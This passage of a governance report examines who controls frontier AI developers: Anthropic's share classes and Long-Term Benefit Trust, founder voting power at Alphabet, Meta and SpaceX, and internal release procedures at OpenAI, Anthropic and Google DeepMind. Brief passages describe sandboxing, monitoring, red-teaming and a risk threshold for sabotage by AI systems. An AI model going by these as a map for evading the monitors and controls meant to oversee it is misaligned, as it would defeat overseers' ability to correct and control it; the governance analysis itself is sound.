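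According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees can ask for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse, for example, to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an effort that clearly outweighs the benefit. Before the listing, Anthropic also had to notify the Trust in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier analysis of the charter, found a notice period of five calendar days for a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes. That is enough time to call an emergency meeting, but very little to find and elect new directors.

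Suppose the dangerous hospital model were Anthropic's, and Amodei wanted to release it. The trustees would first have to learn of the problem, and neither of those examples of advance notice covers an ordinary product launch. They could then request the test results and advise the board to wait. If the board refused, they could remove the Class T directors and elect four people who would vote to hold the model back. This might work if the release were months away, but it would probably fail if the launch were the following week, because the trustees would still be looking for candidates.

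### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, sets out five classes of common stock. Libnanews reports the same division of votes among Classes A, F, N and T in the final prospectus.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Full |
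| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with no general vote | None |

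Anthropic's largest suppliers can't vote as shareholders because they hold Class N shares, which carry no votes. Amazon has also capped its stake at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If a Class N holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares become Class A and gain votes.

Anthropic put about 5% of the company, 846.8 million Class N shares, into a Public Benefit Fund for charitable gifts and other support for its mission. Those shares do not vote, so the fund gives Anthropic's managers no extra influence. Rijo found, in contracts filed with the prospectus, that two other charitable shareholders have given Dario Amodei, the chief executive, irrevocable proxies to vote their shares. He therefore has some votes beyond those of the other founders, but far from enough to control the company.

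Class E is the most unusual of the five classes. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's detailed review of the S-1 in his newsletter thezvi, employees receive these shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. An employee who leaves for a competitor loses them. Employees who pledged the most and stayed will therefore hold the most Class E votes, which probably favours those who believe in the mission and in the founders.

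### A vote with 1,000 shares

Class F carries no fixed number of votes. Its weight adjusts so that it always has 50.1% of the total on general matters, however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. If *A* is the number of Class A votes, the number of Class F votes is:

*F* = *A* × 50.1 / 49.9

With 1,000 Class A votes, the founders' share has about 1,004. The total is 2,004, and 1,004 is 50.1% of it.

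Suppose investors propose that Anthropic publish a yearly estimate of the revenue it loses by delaying models. The founders think this would only increase the pressure to release sooner, so Founder LLC votes against it. Even if every Class A vote is in favour, the proposal fails by 1,004 votes to 1,000.

A real vote would not be that close. The founders together also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, according to the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which is roughly a tenth of the company. They can vote those shares separately, presumably also against the proposal. Low turnout helps the founders too, because Class F's weight depends on how many shares exist, not how many people vote. If holders of only 700 Class A shares voted, the founders' 1,004 votes would be 59% of those cast.

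On a seven-seat board, the Trust fills four seats with its Class T share. Stockholders elect the other three. Class F outvotes all Class A shares combined, so the founders can fill all three without public investors' support. Before the listing, investors with preferred shares elected a director of their own, but the founders now decide that seat too.

Each director has one vote on the board, regardless of share class. The Trust's four directors could outvote the other three on a release, or dismiss Amodei, but only if all four seats were filled and all four directors agreed. According to thezvi, one of the Class T seats is "trickier" than the rest. That may turn out to be a technicality, but it could matter because the Trust's majority is only one seat.

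### When the founders disagree or leave

Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. Each member has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority usually decides, though some decisions need a higher threshold. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four members can therefore direct 50.1% of the company's votes.

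If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F vote generally follows the Class A vote, subject to a quorum. For example, three founders might support a proposal while three oppose it and one abstains. If Class A holders back it by 600 to 400, Class F adds about 602 votes in favour and 402 against, and the proposal passes. Outside investors can therefore decide a general vote only when the founders are split.

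The founders can give away most of their Anthropic stock without losing control of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that they could give away 98% and keep their say over the Class F vote. This removes an incentive to hold on to stock, since under an ordinary share structure every gift would weaken their control. But because Class F has no expiry date, founders with very little money left in Anthropic could control it for decades.

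It ends if too few founders remain:

1. Fewer than three eligible founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row.
2. A further period of 450 days begins.
3. Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it, and Class E expires too.
4. Class A shareholders gain the deciding vote on general matters and on the three seats the Trust does not fill. The Trust keeps its four.

The two periods add up to about 18 months. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board then becomes staggered, so only some directors face election in any one year. A hostile investor who bought most of the Class A shares would need more than one annual meeting to win even the three stockholder seats, and could not win a majority of the board while the Trust kept its powers. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can end Class F.

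The rule still allows a very small group to have control. If only three founders remained, two would be a majority of Founder LLC.

This arrangement was added late. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts of the prospectus and finds no founders' share in the first. That draft, which Anthropic filed confidentially on 1 June, left control with the Trust. The founders' share had appeared by late September, when The Straits Times reported on a copy of the filing. The Trust's board seat was vacant throughout those months. The Trust's directors may well have supported the founders' share, but they could not have stopped it by themselves because they had only half the votes and Amodei broke ties.

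### Who can change or end the Trust's powers?

The Trust has no end date, but other people can change its powers. Published accounts disagree about who they are.

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the Trust arrangement. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also do so, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also make changes without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues called the third route a failsafe that protected investors against the trustees, and said the required supermajority would grow over time. Reports before the listing put it at 85%.

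The company's charter seemed to give stockholders no way to override the Trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* concluded that the Class T stock would last until the Trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not disempower the Trust while that stock existed. Loops reached a similar view of the charter in force in October 2026, which required both the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several share classes for a conversion. The stockholders' failsafe therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was secret. As late as June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper arguing that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust.

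Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus on 26 October. Thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the Trust.

This is hard to reconcile with a simple 85% threshold. If Class F counted towards it with its usual weight, the founders would start with 50.1% of the vote and need another 34.9 points from Class A's 49.9. That is about 70% of all Class A votes, which they could hardly get without outside investors. The founders could also block any attempt by investors to end the Trust, since no proposal could reach 85% without their votes.

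Thezvi's account seems the better guide to the current rules, because the 85% figure dates from before the founders' share existed. The account also better explains Class E, the employees' shares, which vote only on special matters and expire along with the founders' share. Those shares would serve little purpose if employees had no part in a decision like this one. But the account doesn't specify what proportion of the employees' votes the founders would need, or whether there is another route once Classes E and F have expired. Libnanews confirms only that Class T has its own conditions for amendment.

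In 2023 the investors held the failsafe, so the Trust risked losing its powers if it cost them too much money. If thezvi is right, the listing moved the failsafe to the founders and employees. That would make outside investors much less of a threat to the Trust, and the people it is meant to supervise more of one.

The founders cannot act without employees' votes, which is a check on their power, but OpenAI's crisis in 2023 suggests that it may not be a strong one. The OpenAI employees who sided with Sam Altman had to threaten to resign to get their way, whereas Anthropic's employees could vote with the founders against the trustees.

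### Does the Trust make Anthropic safer?

Critics have questioned the Trust's power since at least 2024. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the secret trust agreement could easily leave the trustees without real power, even if nobody intended it to. It also warned, citing OpenAI, that power inside an AI company may not follow its governing documents. The first worry was too pessimistic in one respect, because the Trust eventually elected a majority of the board. The long vacancy in 2026 is better evidence for the second, because the Trust went without its majority when the trustees left the seat empty, though nobody had taken it away.

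A separate criticism concerns who the trustees are. The prospectus describes the Trust as a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October 2026 it had four trustees and one empty seat:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
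- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who joined in June
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist and government adviser on national security, who joined in October

None of the current trustees specializes in alignment. Paul Christiano, an alignment specialist, was among the first trustees and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Kingston, writing before Stubbs joined, thought the trustees could represent foreign policy and economic disruption well but had doubts about how well they understood the ways people might lose control of AI. Kingston did note that Bernanke had endorsed a book about that danger. Thezvi concludes that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

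The trustees' job is to choose directors. People who have run large institutions may be good at that, and a Trust full of technical experts could still pick a poor board. But the directors they have chosen have similar backgrounds. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft, and Narasimhan runs Novartis. If Dario Amodei told this board that a model was safe, its independent directors would have to rely heavily on Anthropic's researchers to judge whether he was right.

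The board also has a safety and risk committee, which can look at such questions more closely than the full board. Its members are directors, so the trustees influence it only through the people they appoint. At OpenAI, the comparable committee has two AI researchers, Christiano and Zico Kolter. Anthropic's trustees could narrow this gap in technical expertise by giving their own empty seat, or the next board vacancy, to someone who can spot what is missing from a model evaluation.

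The Trust reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities that went only to selected organizations at first. This would be the clearest example of the Trust influencing a safety decision. But the Trust was giving advice, and Anthropic's managers had strong reasons of their own to be careful with that model. The episode suggests that the managers listen to the trustees, but it doesn't show what would happen if the trustees wanted to hold back a model that the founders were determined to release.

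Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", The Straits Times reports. In its prospectus, the company warns investors that the structure may lead to decisions against their financial interests. The case for trusting the founders has some merit, since the seven left OpenAI together and have pledged most of their wealth to charity. Anthropic has also spread control among them, whereas SpaceX's listing concentrated it in Elon Musk. With the founders' share in place, a fund that wanted faster releases would have to persuade at least four of them.

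The argument assumes that the danger comes from outside investors, so it works less well for the Trust. Founders can also make mistakes or convince themselves that staying ahead of competitors is the safest course. Morley and colleagues called the Trust "a kind of modest experiment" in 2023. Since then, the founders have acquired 50.1% of the general vote and, if thezvi is right, a way to overrule the trustees with their employees' help. The experiment now depends much more on the founders' judgment.

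## Who controls the other leading developers?

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, most frontier AI developers have no mission guardian. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX are all ordinary companies. If one of them had trained the model that could break into a hospital, its chief executive and board would decide what to do with the model, and only shareholders could replace the directors if they decided badly.

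Founders can replace the board at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX. At Microsoft and Amazon, nobody holds enough votes to do it alone.

### Alphabet's two founders

Alphabet has three classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. The founders and a few others hold the Class B shares. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists Larry Page with 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin with 25.3%. Together they have a majority, although their Class B shares make up only about 6% of Alphabet's stock.

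Neither of Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can win a shareholder vote alone. If Page wanted to remove the directors over a reckless release and Brin wanted to keep them, the other shareholders, who hold 47.3% of the votes, would decide. Both founders gave up their executive jobs in 2019 but are still directors.

Seven of Alphabet's ten directors are independent. The full board oversees AI, and in October 2025 it created a Risk and Compliance Committee for legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, "including those related to AI, as needed". The committee met once that year. It has the same three members as the audit committee and the same chair, Roger Ferguson. The board's two academic scientists, John Hennessy and Frances Arnold, sit on the committee that nominates directors.

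A Canadian group, the Shareholder Association for Research & Education, thought this was too vague. On behalf of a church pension plan, it proposed adding oversight of AI, including its risks to human rights, to the audit committee's charter. It complained that the October changes had removed civil and human rights from the committees' charters, where they had been since 2020. Alphabet replied that the whole board already discusses AI regularly and that broad charters let committees adapt. When the whole board oversees AI, every director hears about it, but no particular director is required to read the test results.

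The proposal won 3.7% of the vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the results, suggests that the proposal had already influenced the company, because Alphabet cited the new committee in its reply. But the proposal criticizes the October changes, so it seems to have come after them and can hardly have caused them.

### Meta's single founder

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder, chairman and chief executive of Meta, can control the company without anyone else's agreement. *Meta AGM Results*, from the newsletter corpgov, puts his votes at about 3.42 billion. That is roughly 61% of the total, judging by the turnout in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal for equal voting, puts his economic stake at 14%. The directors can dismiss him as chief executive, but he can then use his votes to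 replace them.

Meta reorganized its board committees in June 2025. According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the audit and privacy committee oversees whether products comply with the law, including in generative AI, cybersecurity and the wellbeing of young users. A separate risk and strategy committee reviews the company's large bets and whether their risks are proportionate. It met twice in 2025, and its members include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Dana White, who runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship. Neither committee's list of main duties includes severe risks from frontier models.

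The strictest rules on Meta's board concern privacy and come from a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Members of the audit and privacy committee must meet extra independence requirements, and only a committee of independent directors can recommend adding or removing them. An outside assessor also reviews Meta's privacy programme every two years. Zuckerberg's votes still elect the directors, which limits what the settlement can achieve. But it shows that a regulator can impose a check on a company that one person controls, and a similar order could cover tests for dangerous capabilities.

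### What shareholders asked about AI

Shareholders of Alphabet and Meta rejected all six proposals about AI in 2026. The table also includes each company's proposal to give every share an equal vote.

| Proposal | Votes in favour | Estimate without the high-vote shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet: AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 12% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 29% |
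| Alphabet: report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.2% | 38% |
| Alphabet: report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 5% |
| Meta: report on oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | 33% |
| Meta: data protection review of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |
| Alphabet: equal votes | 31.1% | 96% |
| Meta: equal votes | 26.5% | 85% |

The last column estimates how outside investors voted. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* subtracts all the Class B votes from the "against" side. The Meta figures come from subtracting Zuckerberg's votes in the same way. The Alphabet analysis calls its method conservative, but for these proposals it overstates outside support if any Class B holders did not vote or voted in favour.

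Even on these generous figures, every AI proposal would have failed. The founders' votes explain why Alphabet and Meta still have shares with unequal voting rights, but not why the AI proposals lost. Outside investors want more power over both companies, but most of them did not vote for more oversight of AI.

None of the six proposals focused on catastrophic misuse or on people losing control of AI. The Canadian group came closest, asking for oversight of AI policies in general, but it argued mainly on human rights grounds. All six proposals were requests for a report, a review or a charter change. An investor worried about the hospital model had nothing on either ballot that dealt with it directly.

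High-vote shares also make it harder for shareholders to resubmit a failed proposal. The Securities and Exchange Commission lets companies exclude a repeat proposal that previously won too few votes, and the lowest threshold is 5%. At Alphabet, if all Class B holders vote against a proposal, it needs about 15% of the remaining votes to reach 5% overall. The proposal on AI oversight fell short of 5%, so Alphabet may be able to keep a similar one off next year's ballot.

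### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon give each common share one vote, and no holder comes close to a majority. Large fund managers are among the biggest shareholders of both. Amazon's founder and executive chair, Jeff Bezos, has at most roughly a tenth of the votes, which lets him influence the choice of directors but not decide it alone.

This leaves the two boards with more real power than Meta's. Microsoft's directors could dismiss the chief executive, Satya Nadella, over a reckless release, and no single shareholder could reverse the decision. The two boards are also more exposed to investors. If enough funds thought a company was too cautious, they could vote out its directors, who would have no founder or trust to protect them. But large funds rarely try to remove a whole board, so the directors probably have a good deal of freedom as long as the business does well.

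Microsoft has the clearer route from its engineers to its board. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* describes a committee of about 40 senior research and engineering leaders who develop the company's principles. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the council that reports through Nadella to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Alphabet's critics cited that committee as an example because it is formally responsible for AI, but judging by its name, it must divide its time between AI and other subjects.

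In 2024, Amazon's shareholders rejected a proposal to create a separate board committee for AI. The board had opposed it, and oversight of AI stayed with the full board and its general committees. As at Alphabet, this can work well if directors ask for bad news; otherwise, the managers who want to launch a model also decide how much the board hears about it.

### How xAI became part of SpaceX

Elon Musk's xAI, which develops the Grok models, started in 2023 as a Nevada PBC but dropped that status about a year later. Unlike OpenAI, it had never been a charity, so it had no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect.

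xAI took over X, the social network formerly called Twitter, on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX took over xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an early version of its prospectus, describes both mergers as transactions "between entities under common control", meaning that Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time. In less than three years, xAI had gone from a frontier developer with a stated public benefit to one division of a Texas rocket and satellite company.

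The prospectus gives Musk control in several ways:

- Class B shares carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares on sale to the public carry one.
- Class B holders elect a majority of the board by themselves, so Musk chooses those directors as long as he has most of the Class B votes.
- Musk can also choose the remaining directors as long as he has a majority of all the votes.
- SpaceX counts as a controlled company and intends to use the exemptions from Nasdaq's governance rules.

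Musk had 85.1% of the votes before the offering, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX's *S-1/A#2* put his share afterwards at about 82.4%. With that many votes, the separate Class B election makes no difference today. If SpaceX issued enough new Class A shares to take Musk below half of the total vote, that election would still let him pick most of the board. His control of it looks secure, because he held 93.6% of Class B before the listing, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO*.

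Anthropic's Class T share also carries the right to elect most of the directors, but the Trust holds it instead of a founder.

Some of SpaceX's directors are experienced investors, and one, Donald Harrison, is a Google executive. Reuters' *Space Exploration Technologies* (2026) reports that Roelof Botha, a venture capitalist, joined the board and its audit committee as an independent director on 16 June 2026. The directors can advise and question Musk, but he can replace them. Musk is also chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, so a researcher alarmed by the hospital model would be appealing to him whether they went to the head of the company, the head of the board or the controlling shareholder.

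Investors also have few ways to challenge Elon Musk. SpaceX's rules send some shareholder disputes to arbitration and restrict where investors can bring claims, so a complaint that the board had ignored a danger might never reach open court.

### China's private and listed developers

DeepSeek's governance is the hardest to examine among the leading developers. Liang Wenfeng controls the company, which grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he co-founded. DeepSeek has no public shareholders, so it doesn't have to publish a prospectus, hold recorded votes or explain which directors oversee safety. It publishes a lot about how its models work, which is useful to researchers but reveals little about who could block a model's release.

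Two of its competitors, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and its shares carry one vote each. MiniMax has weighted voting, which gives its founder, Yan Junjie, more votes per share than public shareholders have.

Hong Kong's listing rules limit this kind of control more than American ones do. A founder's shares can have at most ten votes each, and only one when shareholders appoint or remove an independent director or change the company's constitution. At least a third of the board must be independent, and companies must have audit, pay and nomination committees. A company with weighted voting also needs a committee of independent directors to check that the founder does not abuse the extra votes. On paper, MiniMax's public investors have more say over its independent directors than SpaceX's investors have over theirs.

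These rules protect shareholders from founders. They do not require a company to have an AI safety committee or to explain who may refuse to release a model. Outsiders can therefore learn much more about a company listed in Hong Kong than about DeepSeek, but mostly about its finances and voting rights.

The Chinese state has influence at both kinds of company, and share registers show only part of it. Outsiders can see that investment funds backed by city governments, including those of Hangzhou and Zhuhai, put money into Zhipu in 2025. But China's Company Law also provides for Communist Party organizations inside companies, whether or not the state owns shares. Regulators can require a security assessment before a chatbot is released to the public. An official's informal request to delay or hurry a model would not appear in a share register. The state could probably stop a release at any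 of these companies, but outsiders can't tell whether it would do so for the hospital's sake.

### Is a large, diversified company safer?

One argument for large companies is that they can afford to delay a release. Alphabet earned $132.2 billion in 2025 and could hold back a model for months without asking investors for money, while OpenAI and Anthropic have depended on outside capital to keep up. Large companies also have more to lose from releasing a dangerous model, since Microsoft and Google sell software and cloud services to the kind of organization it could attack.

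Some evidence suggests that this makes companies careful. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* notes that Alphabet consulted more than 50 outside experts about AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, and released it through a controlled server instead of letting people download it. But Alphabet's main business doesn't depend on AlphaFold, so it was fairly easy to be careful. That will be much harder with its Gemini models, because Alphabet's capital spending rose 74% in 2025 to $91.4 billion and shareholders will expect a return on it.

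Listed companies are also supposed to be more open. Anyone can find out that Alphabet's new risk committee met once in 2025, whereas OpenAI's contract with its safety committee is still secret. But listed companies' mandatory disclosures about AI are much less informative. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* finds that their official filings make grand claims with little data, and quotes a 2025 warning to investors in which Meta covered the risks of its AI work in one sentence. The useful detail is in voluntary reports, such as the one Microsoft publishes every year. The chief executive and finance chief must certify a company's official annual report, but not its voluntary ones.

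The opposing view is that AI safety is overlooked among everything else these companies do. Alphabet's reply to the Canadian proposal supports this view. The board listed the areas of risk that AI may affect, including privacy, competition, child welfare, human rights, staffing and reputation, but did not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. The omission suggests that the board did not have these dangers in mind when it explained its own role, although Google does have internal reviews for them.

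SpaceX's directors have even more to distract them, because they are responsible for rockets, satellites and a social network as well as Grok. The company also rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios, so it profits when a competitor trains more models.

A large company with steady profits can wait more easily, but that doesn't mean anyone on its board is responsible for asking whether it should. On the public record, the second view describes the boards of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX better than the first. Microsoft does better because a named committee receives reports on AI, although they come through the chief executive.

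Fan and Nguyen propose changing company law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. The gap is at least as large at listed companies, and a law that covered only start-ups would miss nearly all the developers in this section. At Microsoft or Amazon, such a committee could be independent. At Meta or SpaceX, it could demand test results and record its objections, but its members would still owe their seats to the founder whose models they were judging.

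## Who inside a company decides whether a model is trained or released?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, senior executives decide whether to train or release a model after hearing from safety staff. The companies' boards, and the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoint directors to them, usually get involved later, unless a rule requires their approval or someone warns them early.

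For each model, the company decides whether to start or continue training, then whether employees may use it, and finally whether to offer it to the public. Outsiders pay the least attention to employee use, even though an AI agent working for an employee may be able to reach company code, messages and servers that a customer's agent could not. A model that can break into computer systems could therefore do damage before the company discusses a release date.

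### The steps at OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before releasing it. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

Astra became the first model to reach Critical for hacking ability in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a suitably equipped Astra can find new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. The hospital model only helps an amateur, so it might reach High but not Critical.

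OpenAI's researchers test a model, with some help from outside experts. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose members are leaders from different parts of the company, then recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees that decision and can halt the release.

It is less clear which staff at OpenAI now assess the worst risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the responsible team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

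OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. During research, the model runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no live internet access. Once employees use it for practical work, it has much wider access, so OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on monitoring.

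The new process also uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power have used them for years. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet make these documents as rigorous as an aviation safety case.

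For the hospital model, the team might argue that filters block requests for help with an attack and that monitors catch whatever the filters miss. A reviewer could challenge each claim separately, which is harder to do with a general assurance that the model is safe. But a safety case doesn't settle whose view prevails if the reviewer and the launch team still disagree. OpenAI's November rules are rather loose on this point, providing only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, whereas the 2025 framework gives both bodies a definite role.

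### The steps at Anthropic

Anthropic leaves the decision to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the procedure. Internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and separate internal reviewers look for weaknesses in it. Amodei and the officer then judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide how to proceed with training or release. Afterwards, they send the report, the reviewers' feedback and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

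Suppose Anthropic concluded that the hospital model was dangerous, but that releasing it would add little risk because a competitor's model could do the same thing. If that argument played a major role in the decision to go ahead, the Risk Report would need approval from higher up, from both the board and the Trust.

This is the closest thing the trustees have to a veto over a model, but it is weaker than it looks because it comes from a company policy that the board can change after only consulting the Trust. The responsible scaling officer also decides how to interpret the policy, presumably including how large a role the argument played.

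Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with every release. If it launches a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an explanation of how that model changes the analysis. For a risky model that only employees use, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy gives Anthropic 30 days to publish this after determining that the model must be covered. Staff could therefore use the model for weeks before the public can read about its dangers.

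Employees can use a formal procedure to report breaches of the policy anonymously, either to the responsible scaling officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one director receives it. The procedure covers only breaches of the policy, so a researcher cannot use it to object to a decision by Amodei that they think was terrible but followed every rule. Most staff can also read the unredacted Risk Reports.

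In April 2026, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the Trust regular briefings, the right to request outside review of Risk Reports, and the power to approve the reviewers, according to the policy's revision history (Anthropic, 2026). These changes make the trustees more likely to hear about a dangerous model in time.

However, the hospital model might not cross any of Anthropic's thresholds. Version 3.0 of its policy has four: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, and one for the automation of research. Anthropic can also assess other threats, and it limited the release of Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities. That decision depended more on its managers' judgment than on the policy's thresholds.

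### Google DeepMind and the three chains compared

Google DeepMind combines automated tests with red-teaming, in which specialists try to get past a model's safeguards. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* adds that the documents for the lab's Gemini models cover content safety and advanced capabilities separately. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent AI model evaluator METR, lists Google DeepMind among nine developers whose policies contain capability thresholds.

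The 2025 versions of Google's Frontier Safety Framework call for a safety case before the public release of a model that has reached one of these thresholds. An internal governance body has to find the case adequate. The framework does not make one executive answerable for that decision, so outsiders would struggle to tell who had approved the hospital model.

| Developer | Who tests the model | Who decides | Who else can intervene |
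| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Researchers and some outside experts | Leadership, after the SAG's recommendation | The SSC, which can halt a release |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, with separate internal reviewers | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | The board and the Trust, whose approval is necessary only if the case relies heavily on competitors' risks |
| Google DeepMind | Automated tests and specialist red teams | An internal governance body | Alphabet's board, which oversees AI in general |

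### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023, matched levels of capability with the protections each would require, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 on 24 February 2026.

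Anthropic's reason was competition. The total risk depends on every developer, so a careful company that stops alone may achieve little. Developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead".

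The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress toward them, though it says the goals are not hard commitments.

Two promises to delay survive. Both concern a "highly capable" model, one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year:

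- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

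If Anthropic and three competitors all have such models and one competitor is careless, neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no lead and not every competitor is safe. The promises also require good evidence about competitors' unreleased models, which those companies tend to keep secret. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company is.

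Thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety promises worthless. In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy campaigner, listed version 3 of the policy among Anthropic decisions that seemed to conflict with the company's stated values. Amodei replied by listing cautious decisions, such as delaying Mythos and filtering biological content very aggressively. Thezvi agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that these decisions required substantial sacrifices.

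Amodei's examples are good evidence that Anthropic is sometimes careful when it doesn't have to be, but they don't address the complaint that under version 3 nobody can now count on a pause in advance. Anthropic may well be right that stopping alone would do little good. But it already had competitors when it promised in 2023 to pause, and such a promise matters only when it is hard to keep.

### How much the frameworks promise

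In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI measured how much these documents commit companies to do. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, they looked for a commitment, quoted the relevant text and explained the score.

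Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a lot by adopting practices already in use at other companies.

Most frameworks don't make clear who has the final decision or a veto. Companies could improve most easily in governance, where the median company scored 20% and the best practices would score 75%. On having a dedicated risk executive, Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25%. The other eight companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored zero.

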